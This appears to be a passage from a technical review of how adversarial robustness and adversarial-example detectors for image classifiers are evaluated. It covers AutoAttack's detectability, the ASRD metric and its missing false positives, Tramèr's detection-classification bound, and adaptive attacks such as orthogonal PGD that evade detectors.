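The audit also requires control over training, so an outside evaluator cannot apply it to a finished model. Adding the canaries may also change the model. With standard adversarial training, clean accuracy fell from 84.22% to 81.16% after Jung and Szyller added them. For a model already released, a minimum-norm attack gives more direct evidence about which inputs are vulnerable. The evaluator can report how many correctly classified test images the model misclassifies after a perturbation of 1/255 or 2/255, and check whether those images share a class or feature.

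## Judging attacks by whether a detector notices them

Evaluators who measure robust accuracy count every altered image that fools the classifier, even if a detector would have stopped it. Peter Lorenz and colleagues object to this in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (December 2021, last revised February 2024). They argue that AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple algorithms and even human observers can detect nearly all of its images. They say other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. They also argue that results on images as small as those in CIFAR-10 don't carry over to larger ones.

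The experiments compare six attacks. Four use a fixed budget: FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and the basic iterative method (BIM, which is PGD without a random start). The other two, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, are minimum-norm attacks. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and versions of ImageNet and CelebA-HQ (celebrity portraits) reduced to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side. None of the networks were adversarially trained.

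### How the Fourier detector works

The detector comes from Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*. It uses the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to rapid alternation between neighboring pixels. For one color channel X with N×N pixels, each wave has the coefficient

$$\mathcal{F}(l,k) = \sum_{m,n=0}^{N-1} X(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (lm+kn)/N}$$

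The coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the wave's strength, and its phase gives its position. The simplest version of the detector keeps only the magnitudes.

Suppose an attack changes a row of four pixels, each with the value 0.50, to 0.53, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.47. The coefficient of the slowest wave is the sum of the values, which stays at 2.00. The coefficient of the fastest wave is the sum of the first and third values minus the sum of the second and fourth, so it rises from 0 to 0.12. The opposite changes would make it −0.12, which has the same magnitude. The detector can therefore detect an unusually strong wave wherever in the image the attack places it.

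Real images contain fast waves too, so the detector has to learn which magnitudes are normal. Its developers compute the magnitudes for all three color channels of clean images and attacked copies (3,072 numbers for a 32×32 image). They then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using either logistic regression or a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. This black-box detector needs only the image. The white-box detector applies the same transform to the signals inside the network's layers.

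### Attack success rate under detection

Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, an earlier workshop paper, applied this detector to AutoAttack. They proposed to score the result by the attack success rate under detection (ASRD):

$$\mathrm{ASRD} = \mathrm{ASR} \times \mathrm{FNR}$$

ASRD is the attack success rate (ASR) multiplied by the detector's false-negative rate (FNR). If an attack fools the classifier on 94.41% of images and the detector misses 10.33% of those, the ASRD is 9.75%. Each attack had 1,500 samples, 1,200 for training and 300 for testing.

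On CIFAR-10, the black-box random forest gave these results, in percent:

| Attack | Attack success rate | ASRD |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100 | 0 |
| DeepFool | 100 | 53.33 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 42.67 |

By this measure AutoAttack never gets past the defense, while DeepFool does so on more than half the images.

This detector does poorly on two of AutoAttack's four attacks. In the workshop paper, Lorenz and colleagues ran the four separately on CIFAR-10 and reported F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The black-box detector scored 94 and 91 on the two forms of APGD, but only 60 on FAB and 64 on Square Attack. The last two scores are below the 66.7 that a detector would get by rejecting every image when half are clean. On an undefended network, APGD with cross-entropy fools the classifier on almost every image, so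 AutoAttack hardly ever uses FAB or Square Attack. APGD therefore probably produced almost all the images that the detector recognizes as AutoAttack's.

### The clean images that ASRD leaves out

ASRD contains no false positives. They can be worked out from the published F1 scores and false-negative rates if the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{2\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}{F_1} - 2 + \mathrm{FNR}$$

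For AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the F1 score is 0.9631 and the false-negative rate is zero. If the test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the false-positive rate is 2/0.9631 − 2, or 7.7%, which corresponds to 23 clean images out of 300. The numbers were probably equal, because the same calculation gives a whole number of images out of 300 for many rows of the published results.

The same calculation for DeepFool gives a false-positive rate of about 42%. The detector catches 47% of the attacked images, so it rejects clean images almost as often as attacked ones. With 300 images in each group, a gap of five points could easily be chance. DeepFool's ASRD of 53.33% was therefore measured against a detector that was close to guessing.

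The pattern is even plainer on ImageNet at 128 pixels. The table shows the black-box random forest's results for all six attacks, with the clean images worked out in the same way:

| Attack | Attacked images caught (%) | Clean images rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 15.3 |
| BIM | 98.7 | 17.3 |
| PGD | 97.3 | 17.0 |
| AutoAttack | 99.3 | 33.0 |
| DeepFool | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 58.7 | 58.7 |

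The DeepFool detector rejects 145 of 300 clean images and 145 of 300 attacked ones, and the Carlini–Wagner detector rejects 176 of 300 in each group. Neither detector distinguishes clean images from attacked ones, probably because the perturbations are so small that an image and its altered copy are classified the same way. Carlini–Wagner has a lower ASRD than DeepFool (41.33% against 51.67%) because its detector rejects more images of both kinds, not because the attack is easier to detect. AutoAttack is also not the easiest of the four fixed-budget attacks to detect, since its detector rejects about twice as many clean images as the detectors for the other three.

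ASRD can give a perfect score to a detector that rejects every image. On the same images, the logistic regression detector for DeepFool flagged every attacked image, but its F1 score of 66.67 means that it also rejected all 300 clean ones. Lorenz and colleagues mark the ASRD as missing in this case, but the formula would give 0%, the best possible score for a detector.

The workshop paper's headline detection figures also leave out false alarms on clean images. Lorenz and colleagues report a "detection accuracy" of 99.3% for the black-box detector on full-size ImageNet images, which is the share of attacked images it caught. Its F1 score of 87.1 implies that it also rejected about 29% of clean images, so it classified only about 85% of all images correctly.

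### Smaller perturbations and larger images

Lorenz and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at smaller values of ε. These are the results of the black-box random forest on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| ε (in 1/255) | Attack success rate | Attacked images caught | Clean images rejected | ASRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 99.7 | 16.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 94.4 | 89.7 | 28.0 | 9.8 |
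| 1 | 56.4 | 73.7 | 38.0 | 14.9 |

Each time ε is halved, the detector misses more attacks and rejects more clean images. At 0.5/255 it misses 41% of attacks. The ASRD still falls again, to 9.6%, but only because the attack itself succeeds on just 23% of images.

An attacker facing this detector could therefore lower ε without knowing anything else about it. This reduces the number of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 but has little effect on ImageNet, where AutoAttack at 1/255 still fools the undefended networks on more than 99% of images at all three sizes. At this ε, the black-box detector does no better than guessing. At 32 pixels, for instance, it flags 51% of attacked images and 52% of clean ones.

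The claim about image size does better at 8/255. Again in percent, with random forests throughout:

| Images | Black-box: attacked caught | Black-box: clean rejected | White-box: attacked caught | White-box: clean rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 89.0 | 34.0 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 95.7 | 39.3 | 100 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 99.3 | 33.0 | 99.7 | 3.3 |
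| CelebA-HQ, 32 pixels | 78.3 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 13.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, 64 pixels | 94.3 | 28.7 | 100 | 0 |
| CelebA-HQ, 128 pixels | 100 | 15.3 | 100 | 0 |

(The appendix lists the largest portraits twice, and in the second listing the rows for 4/255 and 8/255 appear to have changed places. The figures here come from the first.)

On the portraits, both detectors improve as the images get larger. On ImageNet, the black-box detector catches more attacks but still rejects about a third of clean images, and the white-box detector has little room to improve. With a perturbation of 1/255, the white-box detector gets worse on larger ImageNet images. It catches about 93% of attacks at both 32 and 128 pixels, but the share of clean images it rejects rises from 16% to 38%. So larger images make large perturbations easier to detect, at least on the portraits, but not necessarily small ones.

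Image size has a clearer effect on the classifier. At 1/255, AutoAttack succeeds on 27.7% of the 32-pixel portraits, 69.9% of the 64-pixel ones and 98.0% of the 128-pixel ones. Each size has its own network, so other differences may contribute, but the trend fits the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that tiny changes add up to a larger effect when an image has more values. An ε of 8/255 is a much harsher test for a large image than for a small one, and a good result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about larger images.

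### A detector that knew the attack, and attacks that ignored the detector

Each detector in these experiments learned from images made by the very attack it then had to recognize. A real defender might not know the attack. This matters less than one might expect when the attacks are similar. Harder and colleagues trained a black-box detector on FGSM images and tested it on PGD images. The AUC was 97.5%, compared with 97.9% for a detector trained on PGD. (AUC is the chance that a detector finds a random attacked image more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing.)

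A more serious weakness is that none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. AutoAttack's objective does not reward staying close to the original image or keeping the image's Fourier spectrum normal, so the 0% ASRD is little evidence about an attacker who targets both the classifier and the detector. Harder and colleagues left open how well their detector would withstand such an attacker.

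### Other detectors rank the attacks differently

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images are hard to detect from the Fourier magnitudes of the image, but easier to detect from the Fourier phases of the network's layer outputs. Harder and colleagues tested both methods on a CIFAR-10 network. Their black-box detector, which uses the image magnitudes, got AUCs of 60.6% for DeepFool and 56.1% for Carlini–Wagner. The detector that uses the layer phases got 92.2% and 93.3%.

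Very small perturbations can make detection easier. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) detects attacks by checking whether an ordinary classifier and a robust one disagree. Carlini–Wagner images reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 95.2% to 10.0%, but the robust classifier's only fell from 91.6% to 91.1%. The attack had apparently targeted the ordinary classifier and stopped just past its decision boundary, so it barely affected the robust classifier, and the resulting disagreement made the attack detectable.

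Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, provide the best comparison, because they gave several detectors the same attacked images. They attacked CLIP, a model that labels images by comparing them with text descriptions, on ImageNet at only 3/255. They set every detector's threshold on 50,000 clean images so that it should reject at most 0.1% of them. The table shows the share of successful attacks that four of the detectors caught, in percent:

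| Detector | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend-CLIP | 0.10 | 53.91 | 0.26 |
| CSR | 98.79 | 18.55 | 98.99 |
| TTP | 99.77 | 59.08 | 99.64 |
| VoteAlign | 100.00 | 99.48 | 100.00 |

One detector flags almost none of the AutoAttack images, while another flags most of the same images. Defend-CLIP catches far more of the DLR images than of the cross-entropy images, and CSR does the opposite. A ranking of attacks by ASRD would therefore depend on which detector the evaluator picked.

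### Detection on adversarially trained models

DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner have an advantage on the undefended networks in these experiments that they would partly lose on the models RobustBench ranks. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, more than half the images have an adversarial example within 1/255. An attack that minimizes the perturbation can stop there, while AutoAttack may use up to 8/255. On the model of Bartoldson and colleagues, 73.71% of images withstand AutoAttack at 8/255. Judging by known attacks, the typical image therefore needs a larger perturbation than that, at least eight times the typical distance on the undefended network.

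DeepFool could still reach a success rate near 100% on such a model because it doesn't limit the size of its perturbations, but on most images it would have to exceed 8/255. Those larger perturbations would leave stronger traces, or they would fall outside the threat model and count as failures. DeepFool would keep some advantage on images that the model misclassifies after perturbations well below 8/255.

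The closest measurement comes from Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*. They borrowed a filter from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. It predicts each pixel from its neighbors and averages the weighted prediction errors over the image. They set the threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, and the detector then rejected no clean test images at all. They ran PGD against the ordinary and the adversarially trained MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues. The share of attacked images that the filter caught, in percent, was:

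| ε | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.15 | 98.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 4.7 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 84.8 |

With the same attack at ε = 0.3, the usual limit on MNIST, the filter caught every attempt on the ordinary network but fewer than one in twenty on the adversarially trained one. Schöttle and colleagues found that attacks on the adversarially trained network changed neighboring pixels more uniformly, so each pixel was still easy to predict from its neighbors.

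This result comes from one simple filter on one easy dataset, and the percentages include altered images that failed to fool the network. It is still a strong reason not to assume that detection rates from undefended networks apply to adversarially trained ones. Lorenz and colleagues listed combining their detector with adversarial training as an open question.

Adversarial training might help some detectors. *Attack as Defense* (2021) describes a detector that attacks each incoming image and measures the effort needed to change the model's answer. Adversarial examples tend to lie near a decision boundary, so a second attack changes their label easily. If the model is weak, clean images are easy to attack too and the difference shrinks, so the paper suggests adversarial training. Minimum-norm examples should be especially easy for such a detector to catch, because they lie right at the boundary.

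### Detection at 2/255 and below

Detectors that do not look for traces in the Fourier spectrum may cope better with small perturbations. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025) classifies each image twice by comparing its features with the average features of each class. One comparison is sensitive to small changes spread over many features, and the other to large changes in a few. If the two predicted classes differ, the detector rejects the image.

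At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the basic version caught 81% of attacks, and 94% of its alarms were correct. If half the test images were clean, this means it rejected about 5% of the clean ones. That compares well with the black-box Fourier detector, which caught 90% of attacks at the same ε but rejected 28% of clean images, though the two tests used different networks and attacks. With CLIP on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the basic version caught 85% of attacks but rejected about 44% of clean images.

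An extended version, KoALA+, caught 97% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and rejected about 4% of clean images. However, the same paper reports a detection rate of 71.26% for PGD at the same ε, in a comparison that excludes images the detector had already rejected when clean. That exclusion removes too few images to explain the gap. The CLIP results for KoALA+ also contain an error. They list a precision of 0.71 and an F1 score of 0.87, but at that precision even a detector that caught every attack would have an F1 score of only 0.83.

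Li and Shoukry prove that their detector will catch an attack under certain conditions, including that the classes are far enough apart in feature space. The detector caught every attack on the samples that met these conditions, but with CLIP only 510 of 5,000 samples did. Li and Shoukry also warn that a high detection rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. One version of the detector did well on CLIP because the attack had scrambled the features so badly that three separate comparisons gave nearly random answers, which seldom agreed.

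*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a whole batch of inputs at once. It compares the spread of the batch's features and their response to random noise with the same measurements from known clean images. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the test detected attacked batches of only ten inputs almost every time, with a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. It also outperformed earlier batch tests across a range of sizes down to 1/255. But an alarm doesn't identify which images in the batch were attacked, and a harmless change in the kind of images arriving can also trigger one.

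Larger perturbations can be harder to detect. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports a detector that has almost 100% recall for small ℓ2 perturbations but misses some attacks when the attacker has a large ε. The title suggests that the detector rejects images too close to a decision boundary. If so, an attacker with a large enough ε could push an image far enough past the boundary that the detector would accept it. Testing such a detector only at small ε would overstate its recall.

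### What detectability implies about robustness

A robustness claim at 8/255 covers every perturbation up to that size, including the small ones that are hard to detect. If Lorenz and colleagues are right that real attackers would keep to 1/255 to avoid detection, RobustBench's scores would overstate the danger, but they would not hide any weakness to small perturbations. Replacing AutoAttack with an attack that is harder to detect could hide such a weakness if the new attack missed errors that AutoAttack finds.

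Their objection is stronger against the ranking, which can change with ε. But reporting results for several values of ε, as *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* does, addresses this without changing the attack. Their evidence also supports using a detector as an extra defense against large perturbations, and testing on larger images before making claims about practical use.

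Few researchers have answered the argument directly. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) acknowledges that AutoAttack's images may be easy to detect but keeps the benchmark because it is widely recognized and challenging, which does not refute the objection. Current work mostly continues as before. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. *SORA* (2026) follows earlier work in using a limit of 8/255 on most of its datasets, and lowers it to 3/255 for a set of grayscale images. Its reasons are that people should not notice the perturbation and that the correct label should not change, and it does not consider whether an algorithm would notice.

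Hesse and colleagues also cite the detectability of AutoAttack's images as a reason to rate models with FGSM and PGD instead. Switching to these attacks does not address that concern, because they ran both at 8/255, and on the 128-pixel ImageNet images the Fourier detector separated FGSM and PGD images from clean ones better than it separated AutoAttack's.

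## Scoring a model and its detector together

A system that includes a detector can fail in three ways. It can mislabel a clean image, reject a clean image, or accept an altered image and mislabel it. ASRD covers only the last failure. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a score that covers all three. Let f be the whole system, which outputs either a class or ⊥, meaning "rejected". Its robust accuracy with detection on n test images is

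$$\mathrm{RA}_{\mathrm{det}}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[f(x_i)=y_i \;\text{ and }\; f(x')\in\{y_i,\bot\} \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon\Big]$$

An image counts as a success only if the system accepts the clean version and labels it correctly, and then either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. A system that rejects everything therefore scores zero, but would score 100% without the condition on the clean version.

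Developers seldom publish this score, but many publish the rates that limit it. Every image that fails the definition fails in at least one of the three ways, so the share of failures is at most the sum of the three rates:

$$1-\mathrm{RA}_{\mathrm{det}}(\varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR} + \text{clean error}$$

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 clean images, its detector rejects 20 clean images, and an attack gets past both on 19. If no image fails in more than one way, 44 images fail and the score is 56%. If the failures overlap as much as possible, only 20 images fail and the score is 80%. The bound gives the lower figure, so any overlap can only raise the true score above it. However, a weak attack understates the false-negative rate, which makes the bound too high.

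### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Detecting an altered image seems easier than labeling it correctly. Tramèr proved that the advantage is limited to a factor of two in ε, if computing time doesn't matter. Given a system with a certain robust accuracy with detection at ε, anyone can build an ordinary classifier, which never rejects, with at least the same robust accuracy at ε/2. The classifier handles an incoming image x̂ as follows:

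1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose a clean image x satisfies the definition at ε, and an attacker moves it by at most ε/2 to x̂. If the system accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted image, because the system accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different accepted image x' first, but x' is also within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. The system correctly labels every image it accepts in that region, so the label of x' is correct too.

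The argument holds only if the system accepts the clean image, which is another reason to count rejected clean images as errors. It works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the usual norms. Coding theory has the same result. The codewords 1100 and 0011 from the earlier example differ in four places, so a receiver can detect up to three flipped digits but correct only one.

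Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be combined with a detector so that the pair is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever some other image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. If the classifier is robust on a clean image, every image within ε/2 of it gets the correct label, so the detector accepts the clean image. An attacker may then move the image by up to ε. The point halfway between the clean and altered images is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels that point correctly. If the detector accepts the altered image, that image has the same label as the halfway point, so its label is correct.

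This second construction lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy. If AutoAttack found every vulnerable image, applying the construction to the model of Bartoldson and colleagues gives a detector with 73.71% robust accuracy at 16/255. However, the detector also rejects the 1,997 clean images in 10,000 that the classifier labels correctly but that an attack at 8/255 can make it mislabel.

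### Using the theorem as a plausibility check

Researchers have measured robust classifiers far more carefully than robust detectors. An evaluator can therefore halve a detector's ε and ask whether anybody has a classifier that good. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the best one known, or at least better than it. The table shows six of the detectors on CIFAR-10, named by their developers:

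| Detector | Norm and ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | ℓ2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Li and colleagues | ℓ∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Lee and colleagues | ℓ∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

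The first row has the same three rates as the example with 100 images. If the claim were true, a slow classifier could keep 56% accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 2.0, whereas the best classifier Tramèr knew of kept 10%. The same developers claimed at least 74% on MNIST at an ℓ2 limit of 8.9. That limit is larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often substitute a genuine image of that other digit, which the detector is meant to accept.

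The comparison classifiers date from about 2021, and classifiers have improved since. The leading CIFAR-10 model now has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The two claims at large ℓ∞ limits still imply more robust classifiers than this, with 81% at 10/255 and 80% at 13/255, and any such classifier would score at least as high at 8/255. The claim of 96% at 4/255 implies a classifier with 96% at 2/255, which is higher than the leading model's accuracy on clean images (93.68%). RobustBench has no newer figure for the ℓ2 claims because it tests ℓ2 robustness only at 0.5.

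Some developers could reply that they only claimed to detect particular attacks. Most of the 14 evaluations did use fixed attacks that ignored the detector, and Tramèr interprets their results as estimates of the worst case. The check casts doubt on inferring robustness against every attack within ε from those results, not on whether a detector caught the attacks tested.

A more serious objection is that the constructed classifier could never run, because there are far too many images to search even within ε/2. Perhaps a classifier with unlimited time could be far more robust than today's, in which case a strong detector would not imply anything surprising. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, and that it is true for some artificial problems built from cryptography. For natural images, the evidence suggests that data is the bottleneck. Adversarial training already reaches 100%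 robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so its shortfall is in generalizing to new ones. The construction adds no training data, and it uses its extra computation only after training, when it classifies images.

The objection is also somewhat weaker because the search can stop at any accepted image within ε/2, and an ordinary gradient search might often find one. If it did, the detector's developers would have a usable classifier with record robustness, which they could test directly.

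Certified systems provide some evidence that the factor of two is realistic. One certified classifier has a proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector from other researchers has 37% at 8/255. At twice those limits, the figures are 33% and 32%. Tramèr warns that the check means less for certified systems, because unlimited computation clearly would help with proofs.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' claim passes easily, at 66% against 79%, yet an attack designed for their detector defeated it within months.

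### Fooling the classifier and the detector at once

To measure robust accuracy with detection, an evaluator must search for images that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran this search against ten detectors and evaded all of them. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six were much weaker than reported even against a good attack that ignored the detector.

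One of their methods merges the two networks into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". The ordinary classes keep their logits. If z_D is the detector's output, positive when it considers the image adversarial, the extra class gets the logit

$$z_{\mathrm{adv}} = (z_D + 1)\cdot \max_i z_i$$

Suppose a classifier has logits of 5, 3 and 1. If z_D is 0.4, the extra class gets 1.4 × 5 = 7 and wins, so the merged network rejects the image. If z_D is −0.4, the extra class gets 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the first class wins. An attacker can run an ordinary targeted attack on the merged network, and if it succeeds, it fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it is nearly linear, which keeps the gradients at a similar size throughout the attack. They caution that the most obvious loss function often makes a detector look much stronger than it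 is.

On MNIST, one detector caught 98% of the images from an attack that ignored it. An attack on the classifier and detector merged into one network succeeded every time. Its perturbations had an average ℓ2 size of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for an attack on the classifier alone, so the detector made the attacker's task only slightly harder.

*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) attacked the detector of Roth and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The detector adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits drift toward another class, as they tend to do for adversarial examples. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 99% of attacks while rejecting 1% of clean images. They had also briefly considered an attacker who computes gradients on noisy copies, and the detector still caught 49% to 88% of those attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, depending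 on the amount of noise.

Hosseini and colleagues instead imitated the logits of clean images. They recorded the average logits of clean images in each class, with and without noise, then altered each attacked image until its logits matched both averages for the target class. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these images at the same false-positive rate. The attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time, so robust accuracy with detection was about 3% at most, compared with the claimed 66%.

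They then trained a new detector on the imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them. When they added the new detector's output to the attack's loss, the detection rate fell to 1.7%. After they repeated this cycle of attack and retraining 25 times, the detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of images from a fresh attack on it, so its detection rate on earlier attacks did little to predict its rate on the next one.

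### Keeping the two objectives apart

Many evaluators attack both parts with a weighted sum. Let L be the classifier's loss for a chosen target class, and let g be the detector's suspicion score, which is negative when the detector accepts the image. The attacker then minimizes

$$L(x') + \lambda\, g(x')$$

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) explains why this often fails. The attack may push the suspicion score far below zero while the classifier still gives the correct label, so it has used its limited perturbation on a goal it had already reached. A different λ might prevent this, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance, and that value can change during the attack.

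Their simpler remedy, selective PGD, works on one goal at a time. If the image does not yet have the target label, the attack takes a step to lower L. If it does, the attack takes a step to lower g. But a step that helps with one goal may undo progress on the other. Orthogonal PGD therefore removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. When the attack is working on the classifier, it moves against

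$$v = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|_2^2}\,\nabla g$$

and when it is working on the detector, it swaps L and g. The direction v is at right angles to the gradient of g, so a small step along it leaves the suspicion score almost unchanged.

Suppose an image has two values, the gradient of L is (3, 1) and the gradient of g is (−2, 2). The table shows how a small step against each direction changes the two quantities, in multiples of the step size. The attacker wants both to fall:

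| Method | Direction | Change in L | Change in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | (3, 1) | −10 | +4 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.25 | (2.5, 1.5) | −9 | +2 |
| Weighted sum, λ = 4 | (−5, 9) | +6 | −28 |
| Orthogonal | (2, 2) | −8 | 0 |

With λ at 0.25, the image becomes more suspicious, and with λ at 4, it moves away from the target class. The orthogonal step makes most of the possible progress on L without worsening g. A weighted sum with λ = 0.5 would give the same direction here, so orthogonal PGD in effect recalculates λ at every step.

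Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. One detector relies on "honeypots", which are patterns that the classifier learns during training and that ordinary attacks tend to reproduce. The detector looks for traces of these patterns. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time at ε = 0.01. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, orthogonal PGD succeeded every time. Even when the detector rejected half of clean images, orthogonal PGD succeeded 93% of the time and selective PGD 50.5%. On all four defenses, the attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, and the detector separated attacked from clean images worse than random guessing.

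These success rates count only images that reach a randomly chosen target class and get past a detector with a fixed false-positive rate. An attacker who accepts any wrong class would have an easier task.

### How recent detectors fare

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, detect adversarial images by looking for inconsistencies between a network's layers. They train small networks on clean images to reconstruct earlier layers' signals from the last layer's. They also check whether slight changes to the image alter the output unusually strongly. The detector is nearly perfect on CIFAR-10 against attacks that ignore it, with an AUC of 99.99% for AutoAttack.

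The results change when attacks at 8/255 also target the detector. At a false-positive rate of 5%, orthogonal PGD left 33.70% robust accuracy. An attack on a weighted sum of the classifier and detector losses, using BPDA to get gradients through steps that block them, left 20.72% to 23.39%, depending on the weight. These figures cover only images that the classifier got right before the attack, and they do not subtract rejected clean images, so robust accuracy with detection can only be lower.

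The weighted sum beat orthogonal PGD here, so an evaluator should run both. Yun and colleagues also tested too narrow a range of weights. They tried 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the attack became stronger with each increase, so a weight above 1 might have been stronger still. They did confirm that fooling the classifier and evading the detector conflict. The gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for evading one part of the detector partly opposed each other on 99.8% of the 1,000 images they checked. At the median cosine of −0.762, removing the conflicting part leaves about 65% of the gradient's length.

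The gradient-free test left 97.62% robust accuracy, but it is less informative because the attacker saw only the classifier's outputs and so did not search for inputs that would evade the detector.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second network, the verifier, which rejects an image when it gives little probability to the class that the classifier chose. During training, PGD keeps generating images that fool both networks, and the verifier learns to recover their correct labels. In effect, they apply adversarial training to the detector. They attacked the verifier and four older detectors at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, aiming each attack at the detector in question. All of them rejected around 5% of clean images:

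| Detector | Successful attacks that it accepted (%) |
|---|---|
| Classifier's highest probability | 99.4 |
| Energy, a score computed from all the logits | 99.3 |
| Distance from typical features of the class | 100 |
| Trained on the classifier's internal signals | 98.0 |
| Verifier | 57.2 |

When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out the adversarial training, the verifier accepted 99.8% of attacks, so this training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Its benefit did not carry over well to another norm. Under an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, the verifier accepted 95.6% of attacks on CIFAR-10, though that limit is six times the usual one.

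These figures allow an estimate of the verifier's robust accuracy with detection. The classifier labels 93.0% of clean images correctly. At least 96.4% of the targeted attacks fooled it, and the verifier accepted 57.2% of those. Robust accuracy is therefore at most about 42%, before subtracting the clean images that the verifier rejects. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy at the same ε without rejecting anything, and the best current model has 73.71%. The verifier's advantage is that the original classifier keeps its higher clean accuracy.

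Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report much better results from a similar idea. They train a detector on images from orthogonal PGD and leave the classifier unchanged. Before this training, detectors that were perfect against ordinary PGD nearly always failed against orthogonal PGD. Afterward, attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255 succeeded against six CIFAR-10 systems between 0% and 6% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

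Tramèr's check makes this hard to believe. The six classifiers have clean errors of 5.8% to 7.6%, so the bound puts their robust accuracy with detection at 81% to 89% for perturbations of 16/255. That implies slow classifiers with the same robust accuracy at 8/255, well above the record of 73.71%, even though the networks they are built around have almost no robustness of their own.

Another warning sign is that attacks in the experiments generally succeeded less often as ε grew, so those at large ε must have missed errors. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attack's loss stopped improving after a few steps and stayed high. They interpret this as robustness, but the loss would look the same if the attack were stuck.

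Some new results don't include the error rates the check needs. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts an existing detector when developers replace the classifier it protects. The paper correctly attacks the classifier and detector together, but it summarizes detection by AUC, which averages over all possible thresholds and so doesn't give the false-positive or false-negative rate at the threshold a user would choose.

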